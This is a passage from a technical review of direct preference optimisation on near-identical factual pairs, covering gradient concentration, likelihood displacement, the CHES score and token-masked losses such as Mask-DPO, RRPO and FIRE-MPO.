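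Some suffix tokens depend heavily on the edited value. In the sample output from Liu and colleagues, a quotation repeats the limit, a field marks the facility's pressure of 75.0 MPa as a violation ("true"), and a note gives this pressure as 7.1% over the limit. If the program changes only the stated limit, to 80.5 MPa, a pressure of 75.0 no longer violates it, so the model should give "true" a much lower probability. If that probability falls from 0.99 to 0.3, the absolute values of $p_l - p_w$ add up to nearly 1.4, about 70% of the push at the edit. The repeated limit and the percentage raise the same problem.

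Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, analysed these zones in a simplified model whose logits are free to vary, and obtained the same leftover, $p_l - p_w$, for each suffix token. This leftover can make the chosen response less likely, a problem called likelihood displacement. They also measured gradients in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The responses in each pair labelled the sentiment of a tweet with a sentence such as "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement", and differed only in the word "positive" or "negative". They compared gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0 for those at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In the pair they plotted, the similarity was below 0 for the word that differed and much higher for the shared tokens, close to 1 for some.

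This broadly supports the claim, but gradients with a high cosine similarity can still differ more than one might expect. If two gradients have equal length and a similarity of 0.9, their difference is 45% as long as either gradient. Even at 0.99, it is 14% as long. The plot also covers only one short template sentence, and nothing later in that sentence depends on a number.

### Concentration or dilution

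In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) start from the same decomposition but reach the opposite conclusion. They train models to convert clinical messages and scientific texts into JSON, a data format full of brackets, quotation marks and field names. The rejected record is often the correct one with a single label changed. Like Liu and colleagues, they observe that the gradient vanishes before the first difference. But they stress that identical punctuation and field names after that point "need not cancel", and they conclude that near-identical pairs suffer from gradient dilution, in which formatting tokens absorb much of the update.

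Fodeh and colleagues argue from token counts. The tokens that decide whether a record is correct make up about 20.0% of the clinical outputs and 13.4% of the scientific ones, so the other tokens greatly outnumber them. But the gradient terms left over from those other tokens can still add up to a small total if each one is tiny, and the derivation doesn't give their size. It is therefore compatible with both Liu and colleagues' assumption that the leftover terms are small and Fodeh and colleagues' argument, which treats them as large.

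Fodeh and colleagues also measured how the gradient divides among types of token during training. They report that DPO and its variants put "visible" mass on punctuation and other formatting, while their own method, which adds a loss on correct tokens that the model finds unlikely, moves more of it to the decisive tokens. This is closer to direct evidence than anything in the DetailDPO paper, but their decisive tokens include every label, quoted span and link in a record, whether or not the rejected record changes it. A large share for these tokens would therefore not prove that the gradient concentrates on the edit. Pairs in which the program added or deleted a whole record could also partly explain a large share for formatting. They show the division as a heat map and give no percentages when discussing it.

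### DetailDPO's proposition

Liu and colleagues state their claim formally as Proposition 3.1. Let $P$ be the set of positions where the two responses differ, $\bar P$ the set of shared positions, and $|P|$ and $|\bar P|$ the number of positions in each. They assume that

- (A1) the responses are identical before the first position in $P$;
- (A2) every shared position after that has $\|\Delta_t\| \le \epsilon$, for some $\epsilon > 0$;
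- (A3) every changed position has $\|\Delta_t\| \ge \delta$, for some $\delta > 0$.

They then bound the two parts of the gradient:

$$\Big\|\sum_{t \in \bar P} \Delta_t\Big\| \le |\bar P|\,\epsilon, \qquad \Big\|\sum_{t \in P} \Delta_t\Big\| \ge \sqrt{|P|}\,\delta$$

and conclude that the gradient concentrates on the changed tokens whenever $|\bar P|\,\epsilon < \sqrt{|P|}\,\delta$. If the gradients at the changed positions are aligned, the lower bound improves to $|P|\,\delta$.

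The upper bound is correct because the length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths (the triangle inequality). Liu and colleagues cite the same inequality for the lower bound, but that bound doesn't follow, since two opposite vectors of length $\delta$ satisfy (A3) and add up to zero. The square-root bound would hold if no two gradients at the changed positions had a negative inner product.

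Updates at different changed tokens can oppose each other under DetailDPO's own rules. For example, a limit of 67 multiplied by about 1.13 becomes 76. At the first digit the update raises 6 and lowers 7, and at the second it raises 7 and lowers 6. The contexts differ, so the two updates would not cancel completely, but they are not independent. With a single changed token, as in 70.0 and 75.0, the problem disappears because both versions of the bound reduce to $\delta$, so this error is the less serious one.

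Assumption (A2) is a more serious problem. Some finite $\epsilon$ always exists for a given pair, so the assumption has content only if $\epsilon$ is small, and whether it is small is what's in dispute. In the appendix, Liu and colleagues argue that the model's internal state changes by at most a constant $L$ times the change at the edited tokens. But they give no value for $L$, and replacing one token with another is not a small change. They also note that $\epsilon$ depends on how strongly a later token attends to the edited ones. The tokens that attend most strongly to a limit are the ones that repeat it or draw conclusions from it, such as the "true" in the sample output, so the bound is weakest for the tokens where it matters most.

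The appendix also changes the condition to $|\bar P|\,\epsilon < |P|\,\delta$, which is valid only in the aligned case. It repeats the square-root bound as the worst case without alignment, but the worst case is zero.

The proposition also applies only to responses of the same length, because it compares them position by position. Some of DetailDPO's edits change the length. For example, the program drops the condition from "certificate required above 50 MPa". After "required", one response continues with "above" and the other with a full stop, and the +1 and −1 still apply at that position. From the next position on, the comparison matches the words of the dropped clause with those of the next sentence, so nearly every later token counts as changed. Even a threshold edit can shift the text, because multiplying 95.0 by 1.1 gives 104.5, which has an extra digit.

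Pairing each shared token with its own copy fixes this without changing the total, because the bracket is the sum of the chosen gradients minus the sum of the rejected ones, however the tokens are paired. But the tokens in the dropped clause then have no counterpart. Each contributes its whole gradient, whose size depends on how predictable the token was, and the proposition would have to treat these tokens separately.

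A corrected proof would still not cover DetailDPO's supervised term for quotations. DetailDPO divides this term's weight of 0.5 by the number of quotations, so each quoted token in an answer with two quotations gets a coefficient of 0.25, compared with 0.05 from the preference loss at the start of training. Most quoted tokens are not part of the edit. Many may be easy to copy and so have small gradients, but the argument for concentration does not limit this part of the update.

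### What the ratio of 3.82 means

Liu and colleagues tested their proposition on 500 training samples and took the results as confirmation. For DetailDPO, they report that the mean gradient norm (the length of the gradient vector) was 3.82 times as large at changed positions as at the others, with a standard deviation of 0.47. For generic DPO, with randomly generated rejected responses, the ratio was 1.12 ± 0.31.

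The ratio compares the average changed token with the average shared token, but the proposition is about totals. For example, an answer might have 200 tokens, 4 of which differ. That is 2%, within the 1–5% that Liu and colleagues consider typical. If the average changed token has a gradient norm of 1, the average shared token has a norm of 1/3.82, or about 0.26. The shared side of the condition is then 196 × 0.26, or about 51. The changed side is 2 with the square-root bound and 4 if all four gradients point the same way, so the condition fails by a factor of at least 12.

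The required ratio depends on how many tokens differ:

| Changed tokens out of 200 | Ratio needed, changed gradients aligned | Ratio needed, square-root bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (1%) | 99 | 140 |
| 4 (2%) | 49 | 98 |
| 10 (5%) | 19 | 60 |

None of these is close to 3.82, and the spread across samples is too small to make up the difference. The true bounds would be even further from meeting the proposition's condition than these averages are, because $\epsilon$ must be at least as large as the largest shared term and $\delta$ no larger than the smallest changed one.

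Failing the condition does not disprove concentration, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. It allows for the worst case, in which all 196 shared terms point in the same direction. If they were all at right angles, their sum would have length √196 × 0.26, or about 3.7. That is still more than the changed tokens' sum, which would be 2 if they were also at right angles, and close to the 4 it would be if they were aligned. So even under generous assumptions, a ratio of 3.82 does not mean that most of the gradient comes from the changed tokens. If we add up the norms without regard to direction, the four changed tokens account for 7% of the total. That is well above their 2% share of the text, but this reading of the figure does not support any stronger concentration.

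It is also unclear what Liu and colleagues measured. They describe it in words as the norm of a single token's gradient, $\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\|$, but their formula gives a different quantity, a ratio of norms of $\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two responses.

If they measured single-token gradients, the test doesn't measure cancellation. A prefix token can have a large gradient in each response yet contribute nothing to the update, because the two gradients cancel when one is subtracted from the other. The high ratio might then just reflect that numbers are hard to predict. In *ConfPO*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) measured this same norm while training an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on ordinary preference pairs. A few tokens had very large gradients and most had small ones, and gradient size was strongly negatively correlated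 with the token's probability. They worked mainly with SimPO but report the same pattern for DPO. As a rough calculation, the $2(1-p)$ rule gives a digit with a probability of 0.6 a logit gradient of 0.8, and gives other tokens with an average probability of 0.9 an average gradient of 0.2. This difference in probability alone produces a ratio of 4, even without a minimal-edit pair.

Predictability alone doesn't easily explain why generic DPO's ratio was so much lower. Before training, the same model has the same single-token gradients on the same chosen answers, whatever the rejected ones look like. The gap must therefore come from the rejected responses, from changes during training or from a different choice of tokens to compare. The last is quite possible, because a randomly generated response differs from the chosen one at almost every position. That leaves few shared positions for comparison,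 and a largely arbitrary division of the tokens would give a ratio near 1.

If Liu and colleagues instead measured the length of each $\Delta_t$, a ratio of 3.82 is surprisingly low. It means that the shared tokens average about 0.26 times as much as a changed token, even though the prefix tokens should all contribute zero. With the edit halfway through the answer, the suffix tokens would have to average about 0.52, or roughly half as much as a changed token, which would be poor cancellation.

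The notation could also mean that they added up the vectors in each group and then compared the lengths of the two sums, although they refer to a mean norm at positions, which suggests otherwise. If they did compare sums, a ratio of 3.82 would be good evidence for concentration, since the combined gradient from the changed tokens would be nearly four times as large as that from all the other tokens.

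### A measurement that would decide it

The missing figure is each token's share of the pair's total gradient, with direction taken into account. Let $G$ be the bracket, the sum of all the chosen gradients minus all the rejected ones, and let $g_t$ be the gradient of one token's log-probability. The share of a token is

$$s_t = \pm\frac{\langle g_t, G\rangle}{\|G\|^2}$$

with a plus sign for a token in the chosen response and a minus sign for one in the rejected response. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point in broadly the same direction. The shares add up to exactly 1. Identical prefix tokens cancel, a token that works against the rest gets a negative share, and a dropped clause causes no trouble because the formula does not match positions. If the edited tokens had a combined share above one half in most pairs, the claim would be true for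 the gradient. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each parameter's gradient before they apply it, so the shares of the actual update could differ somewhat.

Researchers would need to report suffix tokens that repeat or depend on the edited fact separately from punctuation and boilerplate. They would also need a better comparison than random rejected responses, such as pairs of full answers sampled from the model. One easily checked prediction is that the gradient concentrates more on edits near the end of an answer than on edits near the beginning, because later edits leave a shorter suffix.

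Inner products of this kind take little compute. Dutulescu and colleagues calculated them for every rejected token in about 209,000 preference pairs in about 63 GPU-hours, or roughly a second per pair. At that rate, 500 pairs would take about nine minutes. To reduce the computation, they took gradients only for a small set of added parameters. For each pair, they used one backward pass to get the direction to compare against, then forward passes to get the inner products without storing a separate gradient for each token. DetailDPO allows sequences up to sixteen times as long, which would take more compute, but it also trains only a small set of added parameters.

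Even a clear result would show only where the gradient goes, not whether the suffix terms affect accuracy. A team could test that by training two models on the same minimal-edit pairs, one with the ordinary loss and one with a loss that omits the suffix. If the gradient is already concentrated, the two models should make about the same number of errors. Two earlier experiments on images come close to this test but disagree. Extra weight on the corrected segments added little in RLHF-V, whereas FIRE-MPO gained clearly from a loss that counted only the differing phrases. But that loss also included the comparison with noisy scans, so the masking may account for only part of the gain.

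## Can training on near-identical pairs make the correct fact less likely?

Training on near-identical pairs can, in principle, make the correct fact less likely. The DPO loss depends only on the chosen response's margin over the rejected one, and that margin can grow while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. When the chosen response becomes less likely, this is called likelihood displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes it as a critical issue for DPO and its variants. Several groups have linked it to pairs of similar responses, and minimal-edit pairs are about as similar as two responses can be.

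Training can make a response less likely without making the fact in it less likely. If the wording after "70.0 MPa" becomes slightly less predictable, the model still states the right limit. Training does harm if it lowers the probability of 70 itself. Most of the theory and experiments concern whole responses, so they provide only indirect evidence about facts.

The loss itself does not rule out the harmful case. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that when each prompt has a single labelled pair, the models that minimise the DPO loss do not depend on the reference model, whatever the value of β. The loss approaches zero as the lead grows, and the lead becomes infinite once the rejected response has zero probability. A model that gives the limit as 72 MPa 99% of the time, 70 MPa 1% of the time and 75 MPa never would therefore fit the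 70/75 pair perfectly. In practice, developers stop training long before that point, which keeps the model closer to where it started, so the outcome depends on where the probability moves during training.

### What one training step does

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. One DPO step on the pair moves the parameters by $C(g_w - g_l)$, where $C$ is the learning rate times the shared weight $\beta\,\sigma(-u)$ and is always positive. To first order, a small move changes a log-probability by the inner product of its gradient with the move, so

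$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx C\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

The difference between the two changes is $C\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the lead never shrinks. But each response's change also depends on the other's gradient. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement and distinguish three cases.

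| Inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than both squared norms | rises | falls |
| Between them, with the chosen norm smaller | falls | falls faster |
| Between them, with the rejected norm smaller | rises faster | rises |

Suppose the chosen gradient has length 3, the rejected one has length 4, and their cosine similarity is 0.9. Their inner product is 10.8. In units of $C$, the chosen log-probability changes by 9 − 10.8 = −1.8 and the rejected one by 10.8 − 16 = −5.2. The chosen response becomes less likely even though its lead over the rejected one grows by 3.4.

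Yuan and colleagues found that the gradient for the rejected response often had the larger norm. When they trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on preferences between summaries, DPO lowered the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that both averages also fell on a test set. The effect of the first training step can also reverse later. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) plots a run in which the chosen response slowly became more likely at first and then less likely, while the rejected one became less likely throughout.

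### When the right token must gain

The argument looks weaker at the level of single tokens. Suppose the two responses differ only in their last token and training can move each logit freely. The push is then +1 on the right logit, −1 on the wrong one and 0 on the rest, so if the right token has probability $p_+$ and the wrong one $p_-$, the log-probabilities change at the following rates:

- right token: $1 - p_+ + p_-$
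- wrong token: $-1 - p_+ + p_-$
- every other token: $p_- - p_+$

The first rate is always positive, so the right token always gains. Yuan and colleagues prove a version of this for a model in which only the output layer learns and several tokens start out equally likely. (Their formula for an edit in the middle of a response has $p_+$ and $p_-$ the wrong way round, but the result is non-negative either way.)

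With probabilities of 0.3 for the right token, 0.5 for the wrong one and 0.2 for all others, the rates are +1.2, −0.8 and +0.2. The others gain too because the wrong token was the likelier of the two. Lowering its logit frees more probability than raising the right token's logit takes up, and the softmax spreads the surplus over every token. Larger moves end this side effect:

| Logits moved by | Right | Wrong | All others |
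|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| 0.10 | 0.337 | 0.460 | 0.203 |
| 0.26 | 0.397 | 0.397 | 0.205 |
| 0.51 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 1.00 | 0.680 | 0.153 | 0.167 |

The others peak at 0.205, when the right and wrong tokens are equally likely, and then decline. If logits moved freely, little probability would go to values other than the right and wrong ones.

The whole-response formula can make even this safe case look risky. At the last token, if a single alternative has the remaining 0.2 probability, the chosen gradient has a squared norm of 0.78 and the inner product is −0.42, which gives the gain of 1.2. If 100 shared tokens come first and each adds 0.1 to both squared norms and to the inner product (ignoring products between different positions), the cosine similarity between the two responses' gradients rises from −0.77 to 0.91. But the gain is still 10.78 − 9.58 = 1.2,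 because the shared tokens add the same amount to the squared norm and the inner product. Similar sentences can therefore have a large inner product while the tokens that carry the fact have a negative one, which is a reason to compute these products token by token, as GAW-PO does.

The remainder left by the shared text after the edit lowers the probability of the chosen response. Yuan and colleagues assume that each later token is more likely after the right text than after the wrong text, and show that the chosen response then loses a little log-probability at every such position. The loss is tiny where the model is nearly certain. For "MPa", with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.97, the log-probability changes at a rate of about −0.0004, so even 200 such tokens lose only 0.08 in total, compared with the gain of 1.2 at the edit. Where the model is less certain, the loss is larger. If the probabilities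 are 0.6 and 0.5, and a single alternative token has the remaining probability, each position loses 0.08 and 15 of them cancel the gain. With more than 15, the chosen response as a whole can become less likely even though the right number has become more likely.

Yuan and colleagues' sentiment experiment with GPT-2 small supports the same conclusion. The chosen response became more likely when it was the single word "Positive" or "Negative". It became less likely when "sentiment" followed that word, and dropped further when "sentiment based on my judgement" followed. The first-order formula had predicted increases in all three versions, and they suspect that the approximation is too loose. They plotted the likelihood of whole responses, so the drops may come partly or entirely from the shared words.

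### How shared embeddings undo the guarantee

Real logits do not move freely. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding $h$, and holds another list for each token $v$ in its vocabulary, the unembedding $W_v$. The logit of the token is the inner product $\langle W_v, h\rangle$. Training on a pair moves $h$ in the direction $W_+ - W_-$, the right token's unembedding minus the wrong one's, and this changes the logit of every token by an amount proportional to

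$$\langle W_v,\; W_+ - W_- \rangle$$

If all unembeddings had the same length and were mutually orthogonal, this would reproduce the free-logit result. Otherwise, a third token can gain more than the correct one.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed that the preferred answer can become less likely even when it is a single token, with no suffix that could cause the drop. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model replied with one word to say whether it agreed. The researchers first fine-tuned three models on the preferred words, then ran DPO on a single prompt at a time. The preferred word's probability fell by 0.21 to 0.96, measured at its lowest point during training and averaged over ten prompts.

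| Model | Training preference | Probability of the preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes; "No" with a leading space |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yeah, yes; variants of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never; variants of "Sure" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "Yes" |

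The largest fall was harmless, since the probability went to other spellings of the same answer. But two models trained to prefer "No" to "Never" became more likely to answer "Yes". This happened because "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, so the subtraction $W_+ - W_-$ removes much of what they have in common, and the remainder can point towards an unrelated or opposite word. The preferred words also started with high probabilities, which could rise only a little but fall a lot.

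The same could happen with numbers. For the second digit of the limit, 0 is right and 5 is wrong. Suppose the model's only other candidate is 2, and the unembeddings are (1, 0) for the digit 0, (2, −1) for 5 and (0, 1) for 2. These values are invented, but the architecture allows them. The direction $W_+ - W_-$ is then (−1, 1), and a small step along it might change the logits for 0, 5 and 2 by −0.1, −0.3 and +0.1, respectively.

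| Limit | Model mostly wrong | Model mostly right |
|---|---|---|
| 70 (right) | 0.30 → 0.31 | 0.60 → 0.57 |
| 75 (planted error) | 0.50 → 0.43 | 0.10 → 0.08 |
| 72 | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.30 → 0.35 |

In the first case, about four fifths of the probability taken from 75 goes to 72. In the second, the correct limit becomes less likely, as the planted error already had little probability to lose. The free-logit gain, $1 - p_+ + p_-$, is also smallest when the model already favours the right value and rarely writes the wrong one. Pairs with randomly corrupted numbers may often fit this description.

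*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) offers some evidence that making one response more likely also makes similar responses more likely. After one gradient step on a single pair, the probability of responses similar in meaning to the chosen one also rose, while that of unrelated responses hardly changed. Whether 72 counts as similar to 70 depends on how a given model represents digits.

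DetailDPO seems more prone to this effect than a method that trains every parameter. Updating the output layer changes the logits in the free-logit pattern, which always favours the right token. But Liu and colleagues added trainable parameters only to the attention and feed-forward layers, so their updates affect the logits only through the hidden embedding.

### The CHES score

To predict which pairs cause displacement in longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

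$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

$H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen and rejected response. A higher score means more similar responses and, according to the paper's theory, a stronger downward effect on the chosen one's probability.

They ranked the pairs in two general preference data sets by this score and ran DPO on groups of 512 from different points in the ranking. On UltraFeedback, the likelihood of the chosen responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance, the number of changes that turn one response into the other, did not predict the falls, although earlier work by Pal and colleagues had named small edit distances as a cause. This result is mildly reassuring for minimal-edit pairs, but ordinary preference data contain few pairs that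 differ in a single fact.

The score is of limited use for minimal-edit pairs. If the responses differ only in the last token, the model predicts every token from the same hidden embeddings in both, so $H_w = H_l$ and the score is zero. The score is also zero for both "No" over "Never" and "Yes" over "No", so it cannot separate the harmful pair from the harmless one. The difference between them lies in the unembeddings, which the score leaves out. When the edit comes earlier, only the tokens after it move the score away from zero. Zero is the highest possible score for two responses whose $H$ vectors are equally long, so ranking pairs by risk using this score would put minimal-edit pairs near the top even where the pull on them is negligible.

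### Evidence from facts

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure displacement on minimal-edit factual pairs. Liu and colleagues report error rates for DetailDPO but not the probabilities of the correct values. Their results still limit how common harmful displacement can be, because the detail error rate counts both 72 and 75 as errors, and it fell by more than two thirds on thresholds. The model therefore wrote the correct value more often on average, although individual facts may have become less likely.

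The nearest evidence comes from Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*. They taught models facts that change over time, such as which club a footballer played for in a given year, and then ran DPO with the reference answer as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected. Accuracy fell on all three models:

| Model | Rejected answers that were wrong | Accuracy before DPO | Accuracy after DPO |
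|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13% | 0.844 | 0.485 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 0.885 | 0.738 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 73% | 0.684 | 0.673 |

The losses were large when most rejected answers were correct and differed only in style, and close to zero when most were wrong. Penalising correct answers explains this pattern at least as well as displacement does. A minimal-edit pair always contains a real error, so the Gemma result is the most relevant. In that case, DPO did little harm but brought no improvement.

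Yamamoto and Kawahara's method reverses the preference when the rejected answer is correct, and it raised overall accuracy on all three models. But on one type of question, it made Qwen3 lose 1,001 correct answers and gain 725. Of the lost answers, 71.8% became the answer to a different case, and only 5.0% became the outdated fact about the same subject. Probability moving to a third value could produce this pattern, but so could ordinary interference among the 8,819 training cases.

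A team could easily test this directly. For each held-out pair, it could record the probabilities of the correct value, the planted value and the leading alternatives at the edited token, before and after training. If the correct value became more likely in nearly all pairs, the objection would be much weaker for facts.

### Remedies

The most common remedy adds a term that rewards the likelihood of the chosen response. If this term doubles the weight on the chosen gradient in the earlier example, with gradients of length 3 and 4, the chosen log-probability rises by 7.2 instead of falling by 1.8. The rejected one also rises, by 5.6, because the two gradients point in similar directions. With minimal-edit pairs, much of that rise would come from shared words and do no harm. At the edited token, the term directly pushes down the logits of all alternatives, 72 as well as 75, in proportion to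 their probabilities, rather than targeting one wrong value. Shared embeddings can distort this push too.

In Yuan and colleagues' runs, the four methods with such a term all raised the log-probability of the chosen responses. One of them, Pal and colleagues' DPOP, applies its penalty only when the chosen response has become less likely than under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)] - \lambda\max(0, -\rho(y_w))\big)$$

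where λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (2024) uses a similar switch for mathematical solutions with injected errors. Its loss for these near-identical pairs covers only the step that contains the error, so later steps cannot add to the displacement. DetailDPO's supervised term for quotations does a related job, since the quotations contain correct values, yet the error rate hardly rose without it. If displacement were severe on that benchmark, one would expect a larger increase.

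Razin and colleagues trained models to refuse unsafe requests and compared adding a likelihood term with filtering pairs by a length-adjusted CHES score. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were already refusals, and plain DPO reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. The likelihood term prevented the drop, but keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores led to a higher refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again when more pairs were kept.

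Filtering is less suitable for factual pairs. In the refusal data, most of the troublesome pairs contained two responses of the same kind, so discarding them did little harm. Minimal-edit pairs are similar by design, and keeping only 5% of them would leave DetailDPO with 500 of its 10,000 training pairs, selected by a score that provides little information about the edited token.

Other proposals change the objective more deeply. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the measure of distance from the reference model, and *ACPO* (2026) puts asymmetric constraints on the two responses in vision-language models. Yuan and colleagues suggest dividing the gradient for each response by its norm, which guarantees to first order that the chosen response's probability does not fall. But the guaranteed gain is close to zero when the two gradients are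 nearly parallel.

They also suggest learning a mask that restricts the loss to the tokens that distinguish the responses. With minimal-edit pairs the mask doesn't have to be learned, because the program that makes the edit can record its position. A mask removes the drops in probability after the edit, but it doesn't stop the wrong value 72 from gaining probability at the edited token. Pairing the correct value with several wrong ones might help, because training would then favour 70 over 72 as well as over 75.

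## How can the loss be limited to tokens labelled true or false?

Developers can keep ordinary answers instead of editing the data, label parts of them as true or false, and leave the misleading parts out of the loss. A label may cover a sentence, as in Mask-DPO, or only the few words that differ between two responses, as in the later methods RRPO and FIRE-MPO. These losses mostly beat plain DPO, but one experiment shows that a loss this narrow can badly damage a model unless another term keeps it close to the reference model.

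### Masking sentences

Mask-DPO (Gu et al., ICLR 2025) samples 32 answers to each question from the model it will train. A second model, ANAH-v2, labels each sentence as no hallucination, contradictory, unverifiable or no facts. Contradictory and unverifiable sentences count as false and the rest as true. The answer with the largest share of true sentences becomes the chosen response, and the one with the smallest share becomes the rejected response.

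The loss then keeps only the true sentences of the chosen response and the false ones of the rejected response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mask-DPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_{s\,\in\,\text{true}(y_w)}\rho(s)\;-\sum_{s\,\in\,\text{false}(y_l)}\rho(s)\Big]\Big)$$

Here $\rho(s)$ is the log-ratio of sentence $s$, given the prompt and the sentences before it. Suppose that, partway through training, two short answers about Marie Curie have these log-ratios:

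| Sentence | Label | Log-ratio | Adds to lead in DPO | Adds to lead in Mask-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen: born in Warsaw | true | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Chosen: discovered polonium | true | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Chosen: studied at Oxford | false | +3 | +3 | none |
| Rejected: died in 1934 | true | −4 | +4 | none |
| Rejected: second Nobel Prize in 1921 | false | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | | | 9 | 2 |

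With β = 0.1, the DPO loss has fallen to 0.34, and the weight on further updates has dropped from 0.050 to 0.029. But seven points of the nine-point lead come from a false sentence that became more likely and a true one that became less likely. Mask-DPO leaves both sentences out of its loss, which is still 0.60. Its weight is still 0.045, so it keeps making the wrong Nobel date less likely.

When a sentence appears in both answers, DPO raises its probability in the preferred answer and lowers it in the rejected one, and the two effects largely cancel. The mask in Mask-DPO keeps only the increase if the sentence is true and only the decrease if it is false, so the model learns from the sentence.

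Labelling whole sentences is still coarse. In the earlier example of a ten-sentence biography with one wrong year, the mask cuts the downward terms from 200 to 20, but 18 of those 20 still fall on harmless tokens. Sentences without facts count as true, so a closing line such as "I hope this helps" in a chosen response gets the same upward push as a correct date. Gu and colleagues expect finer labels to work better but knew of no annotator that could supply them.

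Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on pairs from 8,046 questions and tested on 177 questions about other topics. The version of FactTune in this experiment is plain DPO on pairs ranked by FActScore.

| Training | Score by ANAH-v2 | Score by FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.19% | 19.43% |
| FactTune | 56.83% | 22.67% |
| DPO, pairs ranked by ANAH-v2 | 68.44% | 23.43% |
| Mask-DPO, pairs ranked by ANAH-v2 | 77.53% | 25.56% |

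The mask adds 9.1 points on one measure and 2.1 on the other. The FActScore result is more reliable because ANAH-v2 also supplied the training labels. On both measures, though, about a third of the total improvement over the untrained model comes from the mask and the rest from plain DPO.

The choice of labeller also matters, but it is hard to say how much. Ranking the pairs with ANAH-v2 instead of FActScore raised plain DPO's score by 11.6 points when ANAH-v2 was the judge and by 0.8 when FActScore was. It is credible that ANAH-v2's labels are better for training, since using FActScore as the judge should, if anything, bias the result towards FActScore's labels.

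Mask-DPO is also sensitive to how the candidate answers are sampled. At a sampling temperature of 0.25, which makes the answers more alike, its ANAH-v2 score was 65.3%, below plain DPO's score at the default temperature of 0.8. A good contrast between the best and worst answers may therefore matter as much as the mask.

### Rewarding only the words that differ

Sarkar and Etemad (2025), in *Self-alignment of Large Video Language Models with Refined Regularized Preference Optimization*, narrowed the reward from sentences to phrases for models that answer questions about videos. The chosen response is the reference answer, and the rejected one is a wrong answer that the model gave after seeing the video with its frames shuffled and partly blacked out. A language model marks the phrases that conflict between the two responses. For long answers, this language model writes the rejected response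 by inserting the wrong concepts into the correct answer.

Their loss, called RRPO, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RRPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_S(y_w) - \rho_S(y_l)]\big) + \alpha\sum_{t} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)_t$$

where $\rho_S$ is the log-ratio summed over the marked spans only. The second term penalises drift from the reference model at every token of the chosen response, and α sets its strength. For the pair with limits of 70.0 and 75.0 MPa, $\rho_S$ contains a single digit. The shared tokens after the edit, whose pushes do not fully cancel in DPO, drop out of the preference term altogether.

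Sarkar and Etemad argue that this makes training more stable. If no token's gradient is longer than $M$, the gradient of RRPO's preference term is at most $\beta M$ times the number of marked tokens, while DPO's is at most $\beta M$ times the number of all tokens. For two 200-token responses that differ in four tokens, the limits are $8\beta M$ for RRPO and $400\beta M$ for DPO. These are only upper limits, however, and DPO's gradient is well below its limit when the responses are nearly identical. Sarkar and Etemad also claim that the drift penalty shrinks the gradient further because its own gradient is "always negative", but a gradient is a vector and has no sign. The measured drift is better evidence, since the trained model's divergence from the reference model was about 1 with RRPO and 20 with DPO.

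FIRE-MPO applies the same idea to medical scans, using pairs made by editing the model's own answers. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues write the original scan as $v$ and its noisy copy, for which they reverse the preference, as $v'$:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L}_{\text{FIRE-MPO}} = &-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_S(y_w \mid v) - \rho_S(y_l \mid v)]\big) \\ &-\gamma\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_S(y_l \mid v') - \rho_S(y_w \mid v')]\big) \\ &+\alpha\sum_t\big[\lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)_t + (1-\lambda)\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})_t\big]\end{aligned}$$

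The noisy copy has a weight γ of 0.1. The last line penalises drift in both directions, with α = 0.01 and λ = 0.5. (Both papers print the drift term with a minus sign, which would reward drift, but their code adds it as a penalty.)

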